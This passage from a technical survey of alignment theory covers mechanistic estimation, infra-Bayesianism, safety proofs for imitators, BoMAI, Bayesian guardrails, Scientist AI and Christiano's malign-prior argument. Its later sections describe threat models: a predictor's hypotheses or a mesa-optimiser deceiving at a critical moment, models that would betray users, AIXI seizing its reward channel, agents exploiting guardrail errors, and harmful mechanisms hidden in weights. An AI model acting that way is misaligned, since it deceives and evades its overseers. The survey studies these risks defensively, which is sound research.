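A developer could also use its estimates in training, adjusting a network to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe that had never occurred in any sample. Wu and colleagues tried a simple version, training a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

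*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other random problems, including estimating the proportion of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. ARC then hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal property. The squared error of sampling falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, so adding up the squared errors for every $N$ gives an infinite sum, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, which would mean doing at least slightly better than sampling. If so, researchers could have asked AI systems to search for estimators with that property.

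In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false, but it does not refute the matching sampling principle. They now think that spending about a year of researchers' time on the conjecture was a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon become good at such problems.

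### Trained networks and the objections

In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step, which is much harder, is to update the estimator as training changes the network. Training creates relationships between neurons, so a presumption of independence is likely to fail.

One earlier method for estimating the probability of rare events in small language models splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning $n$ states into $n^2$ combinations. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Their alternative breaks a rare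 event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be broken into nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each. This method was less biased, and more accurate on models with one and four layers. But the older method did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, and a safety auditor might well prefer a method that errs towards overestimating.

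ARC has also tried to explain small trained networks completely. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest network ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and that they could not explain one with 432. Modern language models have billions, but ARC hopes that algorithms will eventually find explanations that people could not.

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote a series of posts in 2025 setting out his doubts about how to find explanations, estimate low probabilities, and detect when a network's output looks good for the wrong reasons. ARC replies that much of its current agenda is newer than his posts, but it concedes that it does not fully understand any non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into useful advice for an estimator. It also concedes that it has spent little time on real inputs, which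 follow no known formula, and that it cannot yet say how it would detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons.

Cryptography suggests another obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide a harmful mechanism in this way, studying the finished network would not reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. This would require the developer's cooperation, since an outside auditor could not do it with only the finished weights.

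### Use in a safety guarantee

Kosoy and Appel's theory suits questions that come up often and have answers that someone can eventually check. For example, an overseer might want to know the probability that a proposed change to a program contains a bug. If past changes are a fair sample of future ones, an optimal estimator would give calibrated answers, and no other efficient method could do much better. An AI system that wrote the changes could undermine this guarantee by writing unusual ones, because it covers only the distribution for which the estimator is optimal.

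ARC's estimators would be more useful for a failure that nobody has observed, because they would give a probability for a particular network without needing an example. A safety guarantee would also need a definition of catastrophe, a description of the inputs the network will receive, and an upper limit on the risk. A heuristic estimate is only a best guess, so it doesn't provide that limit. An estimate of $10^{-12}$ would reflect the arguments found so far, and the next argument could raise it to $10^{-3}$.

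## Acting when none of the agent's hypotheses is true

Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees under realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. A bounded agent's hypotheses are normally all false, because it can use only those whose predictions it can compute with its limited resources. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomically large number of states.

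An agent can sometimes learn a hypothesis that it cannot compute. In the discussion under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the subject, one reader imagined a function that gives one of two numbers, the same one for every network of points: the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or the size of the largest group with no joins. Both are NP-hard to compute. But the learner can find out which one the function gives by asking about a network of ten points that are all joined, where the answer is 10 if it is the first and 1 if it is the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that any list of hypotheses that someone could write down and an agent could feasibly learn is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

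### A rule surrounded by things the agent cannot predict

Suppose a machine prints a sequence of bits in which every bit in an even position is 0. The bits in odd positions come from a calculation far too long for the agent to run, and half of them are 1. The agent starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. The rule hypothesis is that every bit in an even position is 0 and each bit in an odd position is 0 with probability 0.95. The coin hypothesis is that every bit is a fair coin toss.

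After 200 bits, the rule hypothesis has predicted all 100 even bits perfectly, but it gave 95% probability to the wrong value for 50 of the odd bits. It gave the whole sequence a probability of (0.95 × 0.05)^50, while the coin hypothesis gave it (1/2)^200, which is about 900,000 times higher. Although every even bit so far has been 0, the agent is now almost certain that the next even bit is a coin toss.

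A third hypothesis that applies the rule to even bits and treats odd bits as coin tosses would fix this case. But in general, the agent would need to pair every rule it might notice with an acceptable model of everything the rule leaves out, and coin tosses are not always an acceptable model. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a Bayesian who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and sees one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The Bayesian's estimate of the probability of heads never settles. After the first seven flips, for example, it is 2/3, just before eight tails in a row.

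### Hypotheses that leave some things open

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts online as Diffractor) proposed infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0, with no restriction on the odd bits. No values of the odd bits can count against this hypothesis, and the agent can use it without computing the odd bits.

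The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in \Psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

Here $\Psi$ is the set, $\mu$ is a distribution in it, and the last term is the expected utility of policy $\pi$ if $\mu$ is correct. Researchers use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst $\mu$. The set also contains every mixture of its members, but this doesn't change the worst-case expected utility, because a mixture is never worse than the worst distribution in it.

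Suppose a ticket pays 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the agent has no grounds for favouring any value in that range. The agent values the ticket by its worst case, 0.4, so it prefers a sure 0.45. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would value the ticket at 0.55 and choose it over the sure 0.45.

A second ticket that pays 1 whenever the first does not would have a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two tickets gets 0.5 on average, whatever the true probability is, which is better than the sure 0.45. This works only if the probability can't depend on how the coin lands.

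People often behave in a similar way. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the example of two urns with 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture of the two colors. Most people value a bet that pays $100 for drawing red less if the ball comes from the unknown urn, and they value a bet on black less too. No single probability of red explains this, because the expected values of the two bets on the unknown urn would add up to $100, so they couldn't both be below $50. If the probability of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet has a worst-case expected value of $40.

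In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy first replied that it is unclear how to average over a set with infinitely many dimensions. The introduction to the subject quoted above gives a more practical reason not to average. A powerful predictor will ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But the predictor knows both answers and what Bob will say, and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian's set includes every way in which the choice of question might depend on the answers. In the worst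 case, she would expect to lose money on any bet, so she declines.

Infra-Bayesian agents can also use ordinary probabilities where they have grounds for them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent that assigns probabilities to sets of distributions and uses them to average the sets' worst cases. If it gives equal weight to one set with a worst case of 0.4 and another with a worst case of 0.8, it values the ticket at 0.6. If every set contains just one distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

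### Learning without changing one's mind for no reason

Updating each distribution by Bayes's rule can make the agent abandon a good plan. The 2020 introduction shows this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, COPY, it receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads" if the coin lands heads, and 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails.

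| Policy | Average reward in COPY | Average reward in REVERSE | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of these plans is to always say "tails". Now suppose the coin lands heads. Heads had a probability of 1/2 in both worlds, so Bayes's rule doesn't change the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Either word now has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

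The remedy is to attach to each distribution a number equal to the expected reward from the outcomes that did not happen. An agent that would have said "tails" on tails attaches 0.5 to COPY and 0.25 to REVERSE. Adding these numbers to what it can still win gives a worst case of 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", as in the original plan. The agent therefore has to remember what it would have earned in situations that never arose, which a Bayesian agent can forget.

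The same approach can handle an opponent that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box holding $1,000. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains one world for each prediction and a fictional rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it contradicts the prediction. The worst case is therefore always a correct prediction, so the agent compares $1 million for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes only the closed box. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent chooses the better option in this problem, and that it has lower worst-case regret than classical agents when some probabilities are unknown. They tested only small problems in which actions have no lasting effects.

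### Regret against a guarantee

An agent that competes with the best policy in hindsight can fail badly when an opponent may respond to everything it does. Infra-Bayesian regret uses a lower standard, the reward that the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start:

$$R_T = T \cdot \max_{x}\, \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

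In each of $T$ rounds, the agent takes an action $x_t$, sees an outcome $y_t$ and gets a reward $r$. The true hypothesis $h^*$ assigns each action a set of possible outcome distributions. An opponent picks a distribution from this set and can pick a different one every round, based on everything that has happened so far.

Kosoy illustrates this with a system that sets a town's traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of these trips is fixed but unknown, and the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the average total but not the split. The system tries to find the settings that keep waiting times lowest under the worst split.

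Her algorithm picks the hypothesis that guarantees the highest reward among those the evidence has not excluded. It repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the outcomes are informative enough to exclude other hypotheses, and then picks again. Until such evidence arrives, the agent gets roughly the reward the hypothesis guaranteed. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about the outcomes that hypothesis allows.

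These problems are called bandits, after the slot machine, because each round is a new choice. Appel and Kosoy improved Kosoy's bound and extended the theory to episodes, in which actions change the agent's situation until the next episode resets it. They estimate outcomes with a prediction market, an idea partly from logical induction. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first algorithm that is also fast.

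| Work | Problem | Regret, leaving out logarithms and other factors | Proved to run in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2024) | Bandits with linear hypotheses of dimension $D$ | $D^2\sqrt{T}$ | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | The same | $D\sqrt{T}$ | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear bandits whose actions and outcomes each form a ball | $\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |

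Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, so the average shortfall is about a thousandth of a unit per round, multiplied by factors that depend on the problem. One of these factors grows without limit as the constraints in a hypothesis get closer to only touching the edge of the set of possible outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak show that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ in their setting, except by logarithmic factors. They first proved a bound of $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 over a million rounds, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it.

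### Pessimism, cost and traps

Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent that always plans for the worst can still profit from an ordinary world. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and low regret against all the true ones means doing about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. If the ticket really wins 60 per cent of the time, then "at least 0.4" and "at least 0.55" are both true, and an agent that considers both will come to average at least about 0.55. This argument depends on the agent having a hypothesis that is both true and informative. If its only true hypothesis is that anything can happen, it may be guaranteed nothing.

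The computational objection is harder to answer. Kosoy and Pathak's fast algorithm requires the possible average outcomes to form a ball. If an outcome is one of three or more separate possibilities, the averages form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The general problem is NP-hard with that shape, and also when the actions can form any shape with flat faces. In these cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

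A useful agent would also need far richer hypotheses than these. Thirty switches that can each be on or off have about a billion joint states, so planning by listing every state quickly becomes impractical as switches are added. If the switches don't affect one another, thirty tiny models are enough. Kosoy is looking for a language that builds large models from small parts, including parts that change at different speeds, and in which a short description always allows quick planning. A prior over such descriptions, which she calls a frugal universal prior, would serve the same purpose as Solomonoff's prior without requiring unlimited computation. One candidate language combines separate parts with a hierarchy of time scales, and computing the best policy takes time polynomial in the length of the description, but nobody has shown that the language is rich enough. Kosoy considers it plausible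 that deep learning already uses something like this prior, in which case understanding deep learning would be another way to find it.

Even with this prior, some simple worlds would be hard to learn. A lock with a 20-bit password has a short description, and a wrong guess does no lasting harm, but an agent needs about half a million guesses on average to open it. No regret bound that grows polynomially with description length can hold for such worlds.

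None of the bounds in the table covers traps, because actions in a bandit problem don't affect later rounds, and in episodic problems the environment resets after each episode. One proposal is to start with actions known to be safe and add others only when the evidence supports them. Kosoy concedes that an agent with a rich prior could do this only approximately.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

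A hypothesis can recommend an action without describing the world. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer consider an agent that repeatedly chooses from a list of options and estimates the reward it will get. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent can test this promise by taking the option, even if it doesn't know why the option might be good.

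An agent is rational by their criterion if it meets two conditions:

- On average, in the long run, its estimates do not exceed the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it and found it wanting. Over the tests, the rewards minus the promises must add up to a total that falls without limit on the rounds when the agent turns the hypothesis down.

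Suppose that in every round the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.08 or a bet that pays 1 if some digit of π, too far out to compute, is a 7. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.09. If the digits are as good as random for anyone with the agent's resources, the bet pays 0.1 on average, so each test adds about 0.01 to the hypothesis's total. Because the total does not fall, the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.09, and because it may not overestimate, its average reward must also reach at least 0.09. The same argument works for promises closer to 0.1, such as 0.099 and 0.0999, so the agent learns to value the bet at 0.1 without computing any of the digits.

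The theory also implies that if an efficient program can find an option worth at least 0.6 in every round, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least 0.6, however complicated the rest of the world is. One can build such an agent by holding an auction in each round, in which hypotheses bid from limited budgets. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that overestimate their rewards run out of money.

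In games, this means that each player's average payoff is eventually at least what it could guarantee with one fixed action. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting guarantees 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem from game theory, showing that rational agents of this kind can settle on any pattern of play that gives each of them more than such a guarantee. They can cooperate throughout, because a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 4 will be wrong if the other agent defects on the same rounds. They can also settle on a pattern that gives one player an average of 4 and the other 1.5. The theory does not need a shared reflective oracle, but it does not predict which of the many possible patterns, cooperative or not,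 independently designed agents would reach.

Like logical induction, the criterion only guarantees what happens eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. It also requires the agent to keep testing hypotheses that predict high rewards, which is dangerous if testing one of them means taking a fatal action.

### A world that is always bigger

Under these theories, an agent should approach some fixed standard. The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024, suggests that a small agent may do better if it never stops learning. If it cannot store everything it will need, it should learn what matters now and replace that knowledge later.

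Experiments on this idea usually limit the agent's memory or computing power by hand. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the agent being part of the world. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so an agent can be a finite patch of cells. However large the patch is, the rest of the grid is larger.

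They score such an agent by its interactivity, which is high if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining their interactivity, while simpler networks that only add and scale their inputs did better as they grew. Interactivity need not be related to rewards, though, so the result does not show that an agent built for a particular job must keep learning forever.

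### Support for safety claims

When an agent has to keep learning, testing it before release is a weaker guide to how it will act a year later. A regret bound helps because it applies to the learning process rather than to one finished program. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can describe people only by a set of possible behaviours. If the people stay within that set and the other assumptions hold, the theory gives a minimum for the robot's long-run average reward, even if the people react to the robot in ways it never modelled. Kosoy and Pathak see alignment as a learning problem of this kind, among AI systems and users who know little about one another, and call their result a small step towards solving it.

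The minimum applies to the reward, so it protects people only as far as the reward measures what they want. It is also an average, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds allows the robot to fail completely in 1,000 of them. That may be acceptable for a robot that tidies shelves, but not for one whose failures can injure someone. Bounded inductive rationality supports a different claim, that an agent will not overestimate its own reward on average in the long run. An overseer could use the agent's estimates to notice when it expects little reward from a task, but the agent could still be badly wrong about any particular round.

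## Safety proofs for predictors and imitators, and what approximation does to them

A system that only predicts, or only imitates a person, seems to need no goals of its own. Several researchers have therefore tried to base safety on prediction, and have proved theorems about predictors that apply Bayes's rule exactly. These theorems assume realizability, so their guarantees may not hold for bounded systems.

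### An imitator that asks for help

Imitation learning trains a system to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, so mistakes have no lasting effect. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption and lets the imitator ask the demonstrator to choose the next action.

The imitator has a list of models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. To choose an action, it considers each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all more probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks for help.

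For example, suppose an imitator is learning to answer customers' complaints.

| Model | Weight | Weight as a share of its own and all higher weights | Probability of a refund | Probability of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.05, the imitator takes A, B and C seriously. It gives a refund with probability 0.5, sends a replacement with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.4. With α = 0.01, it would also take D seriously and ask with probability 0.9.

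As long as the true model is among those it takes seriously, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. If the true model has prior weight $w$, Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays in this set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Setting α to a hundredth of $w$ makes this 99 per cent. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is its probability of asking at step $t$, and there are $|A|$ possible actions, then

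$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \;\leq\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

The imitator therefore asks questions less and less often, though it may never stop. If it asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$, the sum would be finite, but it would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

The bound is very loose. In a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients and 531,441 possible models, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or with about 4 per cent of the clients' requests. The bound for this case is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. No client left in any of 20 runs.

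The main theorem bounds the probability of a disaster under the imitator in terms of its probability $p$ under the demonstrator, but the bound shrinks only about as fast as $1/(\log 1/p)^3$. Even with $w = 1/2$, α = 1/200, two possible actions and a life of 100 steps, the bound is below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-9000}$. A simpler argument gives a better bound in this case. Asking for help can at most double an action's overall probability at each step, so the disaster's probability is at most $2^{100}p$, or about $10^{30}p$.

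All of this requires the true model to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. They also have no general method for estimating $w$, which the designer needs in order to choose α. The imitator becomes computable if its list contains only programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input, but a person's behaviour may not match any such program.

Even if the true model is on the list, its weight may be tiny. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result, Paul Christiano put the prior probability of a correct model of a person at probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$. He also described a case where the number of questions must grow in proportion to $1/w$. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely models and $N$ decisions. At one decision, only the true model is right, and all the others agree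 on a disastrous action. At each of the other decisions, a single false model is wrong and the rest are right. The imitator can't tell these cases apart, because one model disagrees with all the others every time, so it has to ask at every decision.

Cohen considered this case unrealistic. He argued that in practice at least half of the competing models would fail on the first observation, and that the true model's weight would rise quickly while models kept failing at that rate. The remaining models would be those that can predict correctly but would later betray the user. The number of questions would then depend on those models' weight relative to the true model's.

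### An agent that gains nothing outside its room

AIXI would have an incentive to seize the device that sends its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a variant without this incentive, called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. Its actions could affect the outside world only after it had received all the reward for that episode.

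In most episodes, BoMAI acts on the single most probable model of its environment. In the rest, a human mentor chooses the actions. BoMAI is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the squared probability of calling on the mentor has a finite sum across episodes, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

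The sealed room makes power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI might not believe this. For example, it could adopt a model in which its reward is the number in the computer's memory a week later. Until somebody tampers with the memory, this model fits the evidence as well as the true one does. BoMAI's prior therefore penalises models that need a lot of storage, because a model in which outside events matter has to represent the outside world as well as the room. Cohen and colleagues state a formal assumption along these lines and offer some empirical support for it. Under this assumption, BoMAI eventually believes that nothing it does outside will affect its reward, though the theorem does not give a date by which this happens.

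The proofs also assume that BoMAI's lists include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. To meet this assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives, which Cohen and colleagues call "not remotely tractable". A bounded version would act on the best of a short list of false models, and the theorem does not rule out that this model links reward to events outside the room.

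### Limiting the probability of harm

A predictor can also serve as a guardrail, a check that blocks another system's action if the action is too likely to cause harm. Averaging over hypotheses can understate the risk. If the true hypothesis has 1 per cent of the weight and predicts certain harm, while all the others predict none, the average probability of harm is only 1 per cent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

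They prove two results. The first assumes that the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm never predicts less harm than the true theory. The second allows the distribution to change, as happens when an agent's actions affect what it sees. Here the plausible theories are those selected by the imitator's rule. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, their highest prediction is never below the true probability of harm.

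The proof uses the fact that, at every step, the expected future value of the reciprocal of the true theory's weight is no higher than its current value. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows to 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 1 in 20. So if the true theory starts with a weight of 1/1,000, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its weight never falls below 1/20,000.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward is too high. The agent considers 1,024 reward patterns, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 1/1,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, the guardrail still overestimated the danger more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions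 with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger.

A real guardrail would also have to search for the most pessimistic plausible theory each time it checked an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate each theory's weight and find cautious theories. They list the networks' errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to exploit those errors.

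### Scientist AI

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build a predictor of this kind. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares this "Scientist AI" to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety case.

The proposal is to train a neural network, the predictor, to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training data would record who said what, so a company's claim that a drug is safe becomes "this company claimed that the drug is safe". The predictor also has to estimate whether the drug is safe, because this helps explain what the company and others say about it. A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might bear on a question. The predictor then estimates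 how likely these facts are and averages its answer over several sets of them.

The training objective is lowest when every answer matches the posterior. It uses a fixed set of data, so it never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody reads it. When the predictor is in use, a guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues have not yet given a complete algorithm for converting the data.

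Their theorem concerns networks that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail. At any point in training,

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \;\leq\; C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss (the score that training is meant to lower). $C$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies this fraction. The proof is only a few lines long, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the arguments that $R$ and $C$ are small.

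To illustrate why $R$ might be small, Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, making 100 wrong safety judgements for each. If one network in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one network in $10^{20000}$ makes all 10,000. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but this estimate does, and a network's errors often have a common cause. If one network in a million cannot recognise gradual manipulation, that defect could cause all 10,000 errors, and $R$ would be about $10^{-6}$. With $C$ at 100,000, the limit would be 10 per cent.

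They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in the training process favors dangerous networks. But they acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly, and that experiments alone could show that $R$ is large but not that it is small.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said similar mathematics could be used to train an agent with guarantees. The interviewer, Wiblin, said critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

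### Reasoners inside the prior

These proposals assume that a good predictor has no agenda. Christiano argued in 2016 that even a perfect predictor could have one if it used the universal prior, because some of its hypotheses may contain reasoners who choose the hypotheses' predictions to serve their own goals. He therefore called the prior "malign". His argument has four main steps.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and some of these universes contain intelligent life. Under the universal prior, these programs lose no weight for being slow.
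2. Some inhabitants may work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and may want to influence the people who rely on them.
3. They can do this by controlling whatever part of their universe the program reads as its output. They simulate other universes, find a predictor that matters, and write out exactly what it has observed so far. At a critical moment they write something false that serves their interests.
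4. The hypotheses that lead to such attacks may have more weight than the true one.

The true hypothesis can be longer even though it does not need the extra inhabitants, because it has to specify where in the universe the predictor's data come from as well as the laws of physics. Suppose the laws take 500 bits and the location of one particular camera takes another 300, for a total of 800. The inhabitants of another universe would ignore most cameras and aim only at predictors that affect important decisions. If the laws of their universe also take 500 bits, the place where they write takes 50, and picking out one target among those they care about takes 100, their hypothesis takes 650 bits and has $2^{150}$ times the weight of the true one.

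Observations do not change this ratio until the attack, because both hypotheses have predicted everything correctly. The universal prior's guarantee does not rule out the attack either. It allows the predictor to fall up to 800 bits behind the true hypothesis in total, and a confident false prediction at odds of $2^{150}$ to 1 accounts for only about 150 of those bits. The false prediction eliminates the attackers' hypothesis, but the attack may still succeed if that prediction comes at the right moment.

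Each step is open to doubt. Nobody knows whether simple universes contain life, or whether their inhabitants would choose to influence a predictor in a universe they could never reach. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy tried to remove the attackers' advantage by changing the prior. Her version passes each hypothesis's output through a randomly chosen simple machine with many states, which can pick out the right data. This reduces the true hypothesis's penalty for having to locate the camera. Christiano replied that the prior could have other flaws, such as the choice of programming language, and that attackers would need only one. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect the attackers' hypotheses and the true one about equally.

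Another reply is to accept that malign hypotheses exist and have the predictor ask a person whenever these hypotheses could change its answer. Kosoy sketched a method for questions with two possible answers and a person who always gives the same answer to the same question. If the malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε and the true one has at least δ, the predictor needs to ask roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$ questions. If ε/δ were 1,000, it would need about a thousand questions, which is feasible. Christiano agreed that the method worked in this setting, but thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was $2^{100}$ or more.

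Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can describe malicious agents without being one. If a hypothesis containing such agents came to dominate, they argue, people could find it by asking the predictor how it explains the data, and the guardrail would become more cautious because the hypothesis predicts harm. This works if the hypothesis predicts the harm its agents would do. In Christiano's argument, the agents choose what their hypothesis predicts, so they could make it predict that a harmful action is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral prior, in which mechanisms capable of sustaining a harmful plan take up little of the space of models. Christiano disputes this kind of assumption.

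### Whether a time limit removes the threat

Limited computation may not solve the problem, even though no real predictor can simulate a universe full of civilisations. Under a prior such as the speed prior, which takes away one bit of weight for every doubling of running time, a simulation of $10^{120}$ steps would lose about 400 bits. But an exact simulation of the predictor's own universe might take just as long. A strict time limit could therefore remove both the attackers' hypothesis and the true one, leaving only approximations.

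A good approximation may itself be a reasoner. Christiano suggested that the simplest program that predicts well on a real computer will probably work out which aspects of reality matter and focus on them. Such a program could have its own goals without simulating anyone else's universe. A mesa-optimiser is a learned program that searches for ways to achieve a goal. If the true hypothesis is missing, the evidence could favour a mesa-optimiser, because it might predict better than any of the honest hypotheses available until it had a reason to deceive.

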